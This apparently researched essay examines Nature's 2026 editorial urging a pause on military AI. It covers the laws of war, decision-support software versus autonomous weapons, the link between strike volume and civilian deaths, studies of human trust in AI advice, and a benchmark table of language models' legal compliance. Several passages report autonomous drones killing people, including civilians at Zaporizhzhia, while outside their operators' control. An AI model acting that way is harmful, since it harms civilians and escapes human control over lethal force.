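# Nature's 2026 call to stop using AI in war until laws are agreed, and the evidence behind it

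## What the editorial said, and the law it relied on

In March 2026 the scientific journal Nature published an unsigned editorial, *Stop the use of AI in war until laws can be agreed*, which called on armed forces to stop using artificial intelligence (AI) in armed conflict until states agree on rules. Armed forces already use AI for tasks that range from predicting when an engine will need repair to picking out possible targets from drone footage. They also use it in weapons that find and strike a target without anyone approving the shot.

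The editorial came out early in the war that followed the US and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces reportedly used AI to help identify targets, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations (UN). The US government had also been in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which insisted on guardrails against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon eventually labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank. In the first week of March, experts were meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Jones (2026), who covered AI in the Iran war for Nature, wrote that week that any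 agreement was a long way off, partly because a fully autonomous lethal weapon is hard to define.

Nature's editors had written about related dangers before. They published *AI and misinformation are supercharging the risk of nuclear war* (2025) on 24 July 2025. *This must be the year the world comes together on AI safety* (2026), published in January, opened by counting at least 30 new AI laws worldwide in 2023 and another 40 in 2024, and criticised the US federal government for cancelling AI policy work. The March editorial made a more drastic request, asking governments to temporarily give up a technology their armies were using in combat that month.

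### The argument

The case for the pause has five premises.

1. Armed forces already use AI to prioritise targets, according to reports from recent conflicts.
2. There is no evidence that AI reduces civilian deaths.
3. Many AI researchers say that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, are "not yet capable of performing reliably or within the existing laws of war".
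4. There are "no international laws that explicitly mention AI use in war".
5. Existing humanitarian law should apply to AI "as much as to any other military technology".

To support the researchers' warning, Nature's editors cited OpenAI and Google employees who had voiced their concerns publicly, and added, "Their warning must be heeded."

The editorial's claim about civilian deaths is that nobody has shown that AI reduces them. AI might still save civilians, kill more of them or make no difference, and a general could answer that nobody has shown an increase either. The lack of evidence justifies a pause only if the burden of proof lies with whoever brings a new technology into targeting. That is a reasonable view, and the law of war already contains a version of it, since states must check a new weapon before they adopt it. But it is a judgement, and the editorial's conclusion depends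 heavily on it.

The researchers' warning is narrower than the editorial's demand. It concerns frontier models, such as the large language models that now summarise intelligence and suggest courses of action. Many military AI systems are not frontier models. An image classifier that recognises tanks, for example, may also be unreliable, but a warning about frontier models does not establish that.

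The warning has some support in the case of frontier models. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on an international law blog, points out that the laboratories set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support. A model can therefore pass all its usual safety tests without anyone checking whether it can tell a barracks from a school. This supports the claim that the models' reliability in war is unproven, but gives less support to the stronger claim that they are incapable of it.

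No law mentions AI, but hardly anyone disputes that existing law applies to its use in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the laws of war, says in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the rules are technology neutral, meaning that they bind attackers whatever technology they use. The main treaty does not mention drones either, yet drone strikes must still comply with it.

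If existing law covers AI, and frontier models cannot work within that law, then relying on them to choose targets will often be illegal already. The problem would then be a lack of enforcement, which raises the question of why the pause should end with new laws.

The best reply comes from *Toward a global convention on AI warfare* (Okaiyeto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which endorses the editorial. It argues that humanitarian law does apply, but assumes that a person exercises judgement over each attack, and that its general principles become hard to apply once machines shorten the time for a decision and multiply the number of targets. On this view, a state can affirm every principle and still not know how many seconds a person must spend reviewing each target. However, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes a growing debate over whether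 AI calls for additional rules at all. The editorial's demand makes most sense if "laws" means specific rules on matters such as review time, and the general principles are assumed to apply already.

### What would have to stop

"AI in war" is a broad phrase. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on the subject includes logistics, surveillance, intelligence analysis and cyber operations under military AI, along with weapons and targeting software. If the editorial's title were taken literally, an army would have to stop using software that translates prisoners' letters or schedules fuel deliveries, and it is hard to see how civilians would benefit from that.

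Missile defence is a harder case because it protects civilians from incoming rockets and may have to fire faster than a person can react. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems generally run on simple, rule-based software rather than AI, even when they fire autonomously. A pause on AI would not cover a launcher of that type, but it would cover the same launcher with a machine-learning upgrade, even though the upgrade might help it avoid hitting airliners. A rule about AI sorts weapons by their software, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are to civilians.

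*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) concludes from this complaint that people should ask whether particular military systems are acceptable, rather than whether AI as a whole is. Okaiyeto and colleagues support the editorial but also propose something narrower. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and impose duties such as review and human oversight on the rest. They call this more realistic than a ban on every military use.

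In June 2026, Human Rights Watch called for a more precise pause, an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". Translation and truck maintenance would not be covered. The conditions for ending the moratorium included that people operate the systems at a speed and scale within their own cognitive limits, and that the systems be predictable and explainable. One can object to those conditions, but one can at least tell whether an army is observing the moratorium.

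The condition for ending Nature's pause is also loose. "Until laws can be agreed" might mean a treaty in force, a text that diplomats have adopted, or a declaration with no legal force. It might require agreement from every state, the major military powers, or only the states then at war. The history of the main existing treaty, Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, shows why the choice matters. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. If a treaty on military AI went the same way, one could fairly say that laws had been agreed, and the pause would end, but none of these three states, which were at war in March 2026, would be bound by them.

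### Software that advises and weapons that choose

Two kinds of system matter most for targeting. An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

Decision support can flag a vehicle in hours of video, forecast where enemy troops will move, or recommend to an officer which building to strike and with what weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing target lists and choosing means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. Autonomous weapons are used only in the phase in which force is applied,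 while decision support is used in several phases and can shape an attack long before a pilot takes off.

An autonomous weapon works from a target profile, a general description such as the shape or heat signature of a military vehicle. After someone launches the weapon, its sensors scan the surroundings, and a match triggers the strike. The ICRC stresses that the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will be hit, or exactly when and where. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI; a landmine fits the definition because the victim's footstep triggers it. The definition excludes a missile that only steers itself to a target chosen by a person.

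These weapons have already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, after AI had identified the targets. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes an attack in July 2026 in which Russian drones beyond their operators' control flew at Zaporizhzhia with a target profile for fuel canisters. One exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing them.

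When an autonomous weapon misidentifies a bus, it attacks the bus, but when decision-support software makes the same mistake, a person has to accept it before anyone dies. How much protection this provides depends on how carefully that person checks the recommendation. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, can turn an officer into a passive approver. An officer who approves every recommendation within a few seconds is legally the decision-maker but in practice has little influence on the decision.

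This difference creates a problem that the editorial's wording does not resolve. Its evidence that AI is already used in war is about prioritising targets, which is decision support. The long-running CCW talks are about autonomous weapons, and the ICRC's position paper calls for a binding treaty on those weapons but expressly leaves out decision support. States could therefore agree the treaty that campaigners have sought for a decade without regulating the software that prompted the editorial. Blanchard and Bruun lay out the options: add decision support to the existing talks, start a separate process for it, or take no specific approach. Anyone who wants the pause to last until laws are agreed has to say which of these would be enough to end it.

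### The rules on attack

The relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I. Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction, which requires armed forces to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51(2) forbids making civilians the object of attack. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it both makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. When in doubt, armed forces must presume that a person is a civilian (Article 50(1)) and that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use (Article 52(3)).

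Article 51(4) also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the attacker cannot limit. Under this rule, an autonomous weapon's unreliability can make an attack unlawful. The ICRC argues that using a weapon is tantamount to firing blind if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. Decision-support software applies no force itself, so when its unreliability leads to a violation, it is usually because an attacker trusted it without checking.

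The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits attacking even a real military target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

Under the precautions in Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain if they expect the harm to be excessive. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it.

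Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

Customary law, which develops from the general practice of states, also binds states that have not joined the Protocol. It contains rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions that closely match the Protocol's, and the ICRC lists them alongside the treaty articles. Lawyers dispute whether customary law also requires states to review new weapons, though the United States conducts such reviews under its own policy.

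### One invented strike

Suppose an army uses a decision-support system to analyse drone video, intercepted phone signals and old maps. Six families live across the road from a warehouse on the edge of a town. At 10 p.m. the system lists the warehouse as a probable missile store, with a score of 91 per cent.

The legal review should have begun long before that evening. Article 36 covers any new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, so an army that intends to build its targeting around a program has good reason to review it, even if the program only gives advice and is not obviously a weapon. The reviewers would want to know how often the program confuses warehouses with missile stores, and whether anyone has tested it on towns like this one.

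The next rule is distinction. The warehouse used to be a furniture depot, so it is a civilian object unless its present use makes it a military one. The score does not settle that, because the Protocol contains no percentage. Even if the score is accurate, nine of every hundred sites that receive it are not missile stores, and an army that struck a thousand of them with no further check would hit about ninety wrong buildings. The score may also be wrong in ways the screen does not show, and Human Rights Watch worries that the officer will then apply the law to a picture of the situation that he or she cannot test.

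The officer therefore has to check how old the map is, whether the phones belong to soldiers or delivery drivers, and whether a drone could watch the loading doors for another hour. Article 57 requires what is feasible, and if the missiles are about to be launched, an hour may be too long. But the only time pressure may be that the software has produced forty more targets to clear before midnight. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. The Protocol does not say this explicitly, but the opposite reading would let any army reduce its duties by buying faster software.

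Suppose the checks confirm that the missiles are there. The planners expect a large bomb at night to kill eight of the neighbours, and a smaller one at eleven in the morning, when most of them are out, to kill one. If the missiles will still be there in the morning, the duty to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm favours the smaller bomb then. If the trucks that collect the missiles must all cross a bridge with nobody living near it, and destroying it would bring a similar advantage, the planners should choose the bridge under Article 57(3). A warning might save all the neighbours, but it might also give the enemy time to move the missiles.

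The commander must still decide whether the remaining expected harm is excessive. One death might be acceptable if the warehouse holds thirty missiles aimed at a city, but may well not be if it holds two broken launchers. Software can help estimate the number of deaths, but on the ICRC's reading of the law, a human must judge whether that number is excessive and remains accountable for the judgement. If children walk into the warehouse while the aircraft is on its way, the attack must be suspended or called off as soon as the expected harm becomes excessive.

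Suppose the commander instead activates a loitering munition over the same town for two hours. This is a drone that circles until something matches its target profile, here the outline of a missile truck. No officer will be watching the loading doors or checking again for the families across the road. According to the ICRC, the commander must therefore be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time in those two hours, would be lawful. A fuel lorry with the same outline might drive past, or a missile truck might stop outside the flats. A commander might be able to rule out such risks over empty desert, but doing so over a town is very hard. The ICRC therefore wants strict limits on the targets, duration and area of such weapons, and wants them used only where no civilians are present.

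In both versions, the strike's legality depends on what the commander could expect beforehand, not on the number of deaths. A careful strike on the warehouse can kill someone and still be lawful, while attacking on the software's output alone can be unlawful even if, by luck, nobody dies. Evidence on whether AI reduces civilian deaths therefore won't automatically settle whether armies can use it within the law, or vice versa.

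## Why AI could reduce civilian deaths, and why it could increase them

People who hope AI could save civilians point to the mistakes armies make without it. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) drew on about 2,000 incidents in which military operations had harmed civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski worked at CNA, a US research organisation that had advised the international force in Afghanistan. US forces there had assumed that civilians died because they were close to a genuine target, but in about half the cases the forces had mistaken civilians for the target. A precision-guided bomb doesn't prevent those deaths, because it hits the people the crew meant to hit.

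Even when the target was real, commanders usually had not expected to harm anyone else. For example, a family was inside a building that looked empty, or a car drove up after the drone operator had zoomed in for the shot. The commanders did not know civilians were there, so they did not weigh any civilian deaths against the military advantage. Software might supply that missing information.

### Fewer mistakes

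Lewis and Ilachinski propose four kinds of alert. Software could monitor the area around a target and warn the crew when someone walks into it. It could compare the pictures used for the casualty estimate with newer ones and flag changes, such as extra cars outside a house. It could also detect that a drone is no longer following the vehicle it started with, or spot a red cross or red crescent that the crew has missed. Because none of these tools picks targets, a false alarm delays a strike, while a false alarm from target-finding software can kill someone. The main danger is that a crew may treat the lack of an alert as proof that nobody is there.

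Some of this software exists. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool from Palantir, a data company that supplies the Pentagon. The tool searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. Optional AI tools also look for signs of civilians in videos, aid workers' reports and social media posts. The customer chooses the radius and the data, so how well the tool protects civilians depends on how carefully the army sets it up.

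Better information could also have legal effects, since expected harm matters in law. The legal researcher Yéelen Marie Geairon argues on the ICRC's blog that AI changes what decision-makers can anticipate. A commander who has seen an alert about a family can hardly claim to have expected no deaths. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites an argument that the duty to take constant care of civilians includes trying to use AI to inform attack planners. If that is right, a pause on all military AI would stop armies from taking some precautions required by law.

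The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the CCW talks, makes a case that covers weapons as well as advice. More accurate weapons can do the same job with fewer bombs and smaller warheads. Planning software can estimate the damage from a strike in minutes rather than hours or days, so planners can repeat the estimate as conditions change. Robots can scout ahead of a patrol and draw fire in place of soldiers, who then have less need to shoot back at once.

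In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It feels no anger, fear or wish for revenge, and CNAS's *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015) adds that it does not get tired. It may have better sensors than a person and combine information faster. It could report crimes by the soldiers it works with. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to what one already believes. Arkin mentions that this tendency is believed to have led the crew of the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

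Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, who often fall short of the law. An earlier article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, cites a 2006 US military survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

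These figures matter most for troops on the ground. They are less relevant to air strikes planned from a distance, and the incidents behind CNA's proposals were accidents, which calm people cause too. Better information is therefore a stronger argument for decision-support software than the absence of rage. Arkin also expected robots to outperform people "not soon and not easily", and supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. That moratorium could end without any new law, whereas Nature's editors want a pause until states agree laws.

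### Errors, data and time

Software can also make its own mistakes and repeat them. If two analysts working separately each miss one school in ten, both will miss the same school about one time in a hundred. If they rely on the same outdated map, both can miss it one time in ten, so the second analyst adds no protection. An army that runs all its targeting through one system risks losing independent checks. But once someone finds a fault in shared software, engineers can correct it everywhere, which is easier than changing the habits of a thousand analysts.

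Mistakes can occur at several stages of verifying a target. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* divides the process into legal qualification (deciding what sort of person or object is a lawful target), classification (deciding that a particular one is of that sort), and identification and location. Suppose that each stage is right 95 per cent of the time and that the errors are independent. All three will then be right about 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so about one recommendation in seven will be wrong. People's errors compound in the same way, but software can go through all three stages thousands of times before anyone notices a pattern.

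Armies collect huge amounts of data on the enemy and comparatively little on civilians, according to Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, by a former member of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre. Lewis and Ilachinski found that the studies of daily life that planners make before a strike tend to include threats but not civilian or humanitarian sites. They also found that militaries did not correct their models of expected casualties against the results of real strikes. AI trained on such records would be better at identifying fighters than the civilians near them.

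AI may also leave less time to check targets. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), said that the faster pace had put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly. An army can use the time that software saves to check a building again or to find more buildings to bomb, and much of the disagreement over military AI is about which it will do.

Lewis and Ilachinski were not confident about the answer. They saw no military seeking tools because they could protect civilians, and called what remained "a matter of will". The Just Security article is more pessimistic. It found no sign of dedicated money for AI that protects civilians, although the Pentagon's AI budget for 2026 was over $13 billion.

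### The principle of restraint

Legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that AI could greatly increase destruction even if engineers solved all these problems and every target the software found was lawful. Their article on "limitless war" appears in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), and Shereshevsky summarises the argument in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

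The argument starts from the law, which forbids some attacks, such as those aimed at civilians, but never requires an army to attack a lawful target. Armies have usually used much less violence than the law allows. Sometimes they held back for moral or practical reasons, but often they lacked the capacity to do more, because analysts needed a long time to find and confirm each target.

Decision-support software removes much of that last limit, the shortage of targets. An army that still has strong moral or practical reasons to hold back may ignore most of the new targets. But if an army hates its enemy and wants to hit as much as possible, the shortage may have been its main restraint. It can now get much closer to the maximum harm the law allows, so civilian deaths can rise a great deal even if every strike is lawful.

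The proportionality rule offers limited help because commanders apply it one strike at a time. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, imagines an army that carries out 1,000 lawful strikes in a day and kills thousands of civilians, and asks whether the law has fallen behind. In principle, the law should allow less harm with each further strike on a beaten enemy, because each brings less military advantage. But an officer assessing a single target may not consider the earlier strikes.

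Air & Space Forces Magazine gives an example of restraint. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, an American F-16 pilot, was escorting a convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed Cantwell and a second pilot to bomb the buildings. They held back because they feared killing people in nearby houses and the enemy fire was doing little damage. Fifteen minutes later a gunship arrived and destroyed the firing positions.

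A weapon programmed to attack whenever the law permits would have bombed the town. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than people do. Arkin would presumably answer that a robot has no life of its own to protect and can wait longer than any pilot before attacking. But it would wait longer only if the army that bought it wanted it to.

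Software may also expand what counts as a target. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett warn that a car that moves oddly or a building linked to suspected militants can become a target based on data alone. This danger differs from the one Shereshevsky describes because many of these additional targets may not be lawful.

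### Strikes multiplied by deaths per strike

The case for precision and the case about scale can both be right, because they concern different parts of one calculation:

**total civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike**

Precision lowers the average number of civilians killed per strike, but a larger supply of targets raises the number of strikes, so total deaths can rise even as deaths per strike fall. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that kill two civilians each, or 200 in all. If it then uses AI and halves the deaths per strike but carries out three times as many strikes, 300 civilians die, an increase of 50 per cent.

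If the number of strikes rises by a factor of *k*, deaths per strike must fall by a fraction 1 − 1/*k* to keep total deaths the same. For example, deaths per strike must fall by half if strikes double, and by 90 per cent if they rise tenfold.

Shereshevsky gives a more extreme hypothetical example, in which people might find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system might find 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If the army struck them all, civilian deaths per strike would have to fall by about 99.5 per cent to keep total deaths from rising, for example from two per strike to one in every 91 strikes. A large increase in targets could therefore cancel out even a large improvement in accuracy.

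CNA's figures suggest that if software had prevented every misidentification in Afghanistan and changed nothing else, harmful incidents would have fallen by roughly half. Doubling the number of strikes would have cancelled out that reduction. This comparison is rough because some incidents kill many more people than others, but it favors the software, since nobody has a system that never mistakes a civilian for a target.

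The two factors also affect each other. A team that spends 40 hours checking each of 100 targets needs 4,000 hours. If it has to check 18,250 targets in the same time, it gets about 13 minutes for each. Unless the army hires far more reviewers or the software does some of the checking well, the extra strikes will tend to increase the deaths per strike. *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, another of Arkin's articles, says that armies should accept this technology only if it causes fewer noncombatant casualties than soldiers do. A machine could meet that standard on each strike and still cause more casualties over a whole war if it leads to many more strikes.

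### Would the number of strikes really rise?

The multiplication is always correct, but it does not predict how many strikes an army will carry out. In some cases precision lowers that number too. US aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam with hundreds of sorties and bombs over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. There was only one bridge, so better aim meant fewer attacks. Laser guidance is not AI, but the US working paper uses the case to argue that accurate weapons need fewer shots. That argument works best when the list of targets is fixed, but Shereshevsky is concerned about software that makes the list longer.

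AI-assisted strikes may also replace worse attacks. If an army would otherwise have shelled a district with unguided artillery, even a large number of careful strikes might kill fewer people. The effect therefore depends on what the army would have done without AI. Shereshevsky leaves this open for high-intensity urban wars between bitter enemies, where armies might pursue widespread targeting even without AI, within the limits of what people can manage.

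A faster campaign might also end a war sooner. An army that carries out 300 strikes a month for four months makes as many strikes as one that carries out 100 a month for a year. If its strikes are also half as deadly to civilians, it kills half as many civilians. But wars often continue after armies have destroyed thousands of targets. In a related argument in Air & Space Forces Magazine, David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, says restrictive rules made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. The question is fair, but nobody can know the answer, and a general could ask it about almost any strike that did not happen.

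Deptula's experience also counts against the idea that armies always strike whatever they find. Early in the Afghan war, a four-star general had to approve every bomb, and in Syria in 2015 approval for one target could take more than 45 days. Under those rules, faster software would have made little difference to the number of strikes. But governments can relax such rules quickly. Deptula expects a war with China to involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and would not use the civilian-protection tools to plan attacks on an invasion fleet or supply lines in such a war. This suggests that the tools may be used least when there are the most strikes.

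A shortage of bombs and aircraft won't necessarily limit the number of strikes either. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, according to a White House count reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is over 340 a day, far more than the 50 in Shereshevsky's illustration. The number of strikes a large air force carries out therefore depends heavily on what its commanders and government want.

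Policy can also reduce deaths per strike without AI. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm in Afghanistan fell by 20 per cent within a year after commanders used data on past incidents to change their guidance on air strikes and checkpoints. But forces also stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, and harm rose because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers. Armies would need to measure the effects of AI tools just as carefully, and to count total deaths as well as deaths per strike.

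### Stricter proportionality for AI-assisted strikes

Shany and Shereshevsky consider changing the proportionality rule to restore some of the lost restraint. Under one version, an AI-assisted strike would be presumed illegal if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets.

A threshold for civilian deaths would limit the harm from each strike but not the number of strikes. If the limit were five deaths, an army could carry out 1,000 strikes that each killed four civilians, 4,000 in total, without triggering the presumption. Commanders might also come to treat five deaths as an allowance. Restricting AI to high-value targets would help more, because it would shorten the list of targets. But Shereshevsky acknowledges that high-value targets are hard to define, and an army under pressure would be tempted to put more and more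 people in that category.

Shereshevsky also worries that a stricter rule would give a defending force more reason to place its soldiers and weapons among civilians, because having more civilians nearby could make a strike illegal. Placing them there for that purpose is already unlawful.

A rule that applies only to AI-assisted strikes could also lead commanders to attack with less information. If the software is better than people at noticing a family in a building, a commander who wanted more freedom could switch it off. Outsiders would struggle to tell which rule applied to a given strike. Hehir writes that when people asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon answered that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. A stricter standard for AI-assisted attacks would require armies to record when they use AI. Applying that standard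 to all attacks would avoid the problem, but getting states to accept this would be much harder.

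## What controlled experiments have found

No experiment measures how AI affects civilian deaths in war, because researchers can't run the same war with and without it. They have instead tested whether people check an AI system's advice before accepting it, whether language models follow the laws of war when planning an attack, and how readily those models escalate a crisis.

### People who receive AI advice

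Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to distrust a machine's recommendation more than a person's, and either bias can lead to civilian deaths. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner as a case of rejecting good advice. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress and fired.

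Legal scholars often assume that officers will defer to targeting software, but Shereshevsky complains that they rarely offer evidence. He tested the assumption with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published in July. They built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants decided whether to approve strikes, with some receiving the information from human intelligence officers and others from the software.

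Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from the officers, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave more detail about the basis for a recommendation. They found no automation bias. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data with each strike, and men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If that summary is right, the human failings that worry Arkin affect decisions made at a screen as well as on patrol.

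This is the most relevant experiment on people, because its participants were military and the task was approving strikes. But Shereshevsky reports only the direction of the gap, not its size, and a gap between two groups does not show how carefully either group checked the recommendations. If participants approved 80 per cent of the strikes that officers recommended and 70 per cent of those that software recommended, they would show algorithm aversion and still accept most of what the software proposed.

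According to the abstract, explanations led people to evaluate the software's advice more thoughtfully. But an explanation can also persuade people without informing them. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

An older experiment separates justified trust from unjustified trust more clearly, because participants could check the answers to the easier half of its questions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), published in a journal in 2024, reports a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features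 were hidden. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the suggestion would be right.

Horowitz and Kahn found the greatest risk among people with a little knowledge of AI. Those with the least experience of it were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew somewhat more, and levelled off among those who knew the most. This is a reason to train officers properly, since a short introductory course might leave them more trusting of AI than before.

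In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. As a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, good or bad, the figures were 3.9 and 9.0 per cent.

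The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that aversion is far more common than automation bias. Those figures are probably too high. Each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have included it (236 × 5 × 4/9). The paper counts 516, so the percentages seem to cover every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the cadet's first answer already matched it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching AI advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

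The cadets were influenced more by how well tested the adviser was said to be than by whether it was a machine. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was labelled well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was labelled still in testing, while the difference between AI and human advisers was negligible. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be if the labels were honest, as they might be in an army, but the researchers had assigned right and wrong answers at random, so the cadets were trusting a label unrelated to the adviser's accuracy.

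About half the advice in this test was wrong, and no army would keep a system that inaccurate. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen the software get 200 targets right may therefore check the next one less carefully than these cadets did. The test also left out errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Such errors are the main danger with the civilian-protection alerts that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed, so the cadets' results offer little reassurance about those alerts.

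*Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*, from the Australian Army Research Centre, describes experiments in which AI inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions, for better or worse. Participants seemed confident enough in what they could see for themselves, but an officer approving an air strike from a distant headquarters can see much less directly.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people automatically defer to AI. They are weaker evidence about how officers behave in war, because the participants knew that nobody would die and had no commander pressing them to find more targets quickly. *Black Box Warfare* mentions reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think these early reports were probably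 wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. But commanders can also trust software more than its accuracy warrants, and if their standing orders require officers to do the same, an officer's private scepticism may not save lives.

### Models that apply the laws of war

The editorial's warning about frontier models concerns the quality of their advice. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in January and February 2026, shortly before the editorial appeared. The researchers gave nine language models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The dilemmas included human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Each model had to recommend a course of action, and its compliance score was the share of legal constraints that its recommendations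 respected.

| Model | Compliance score | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even the best model broke about one constraint in twelve. This supports the editorial's judgement of the models of its time, at least if "reliably" means that an officer could act on the advice without checking it. The scores compare models only with one another, so they do not show whether the models did worse than human officers.

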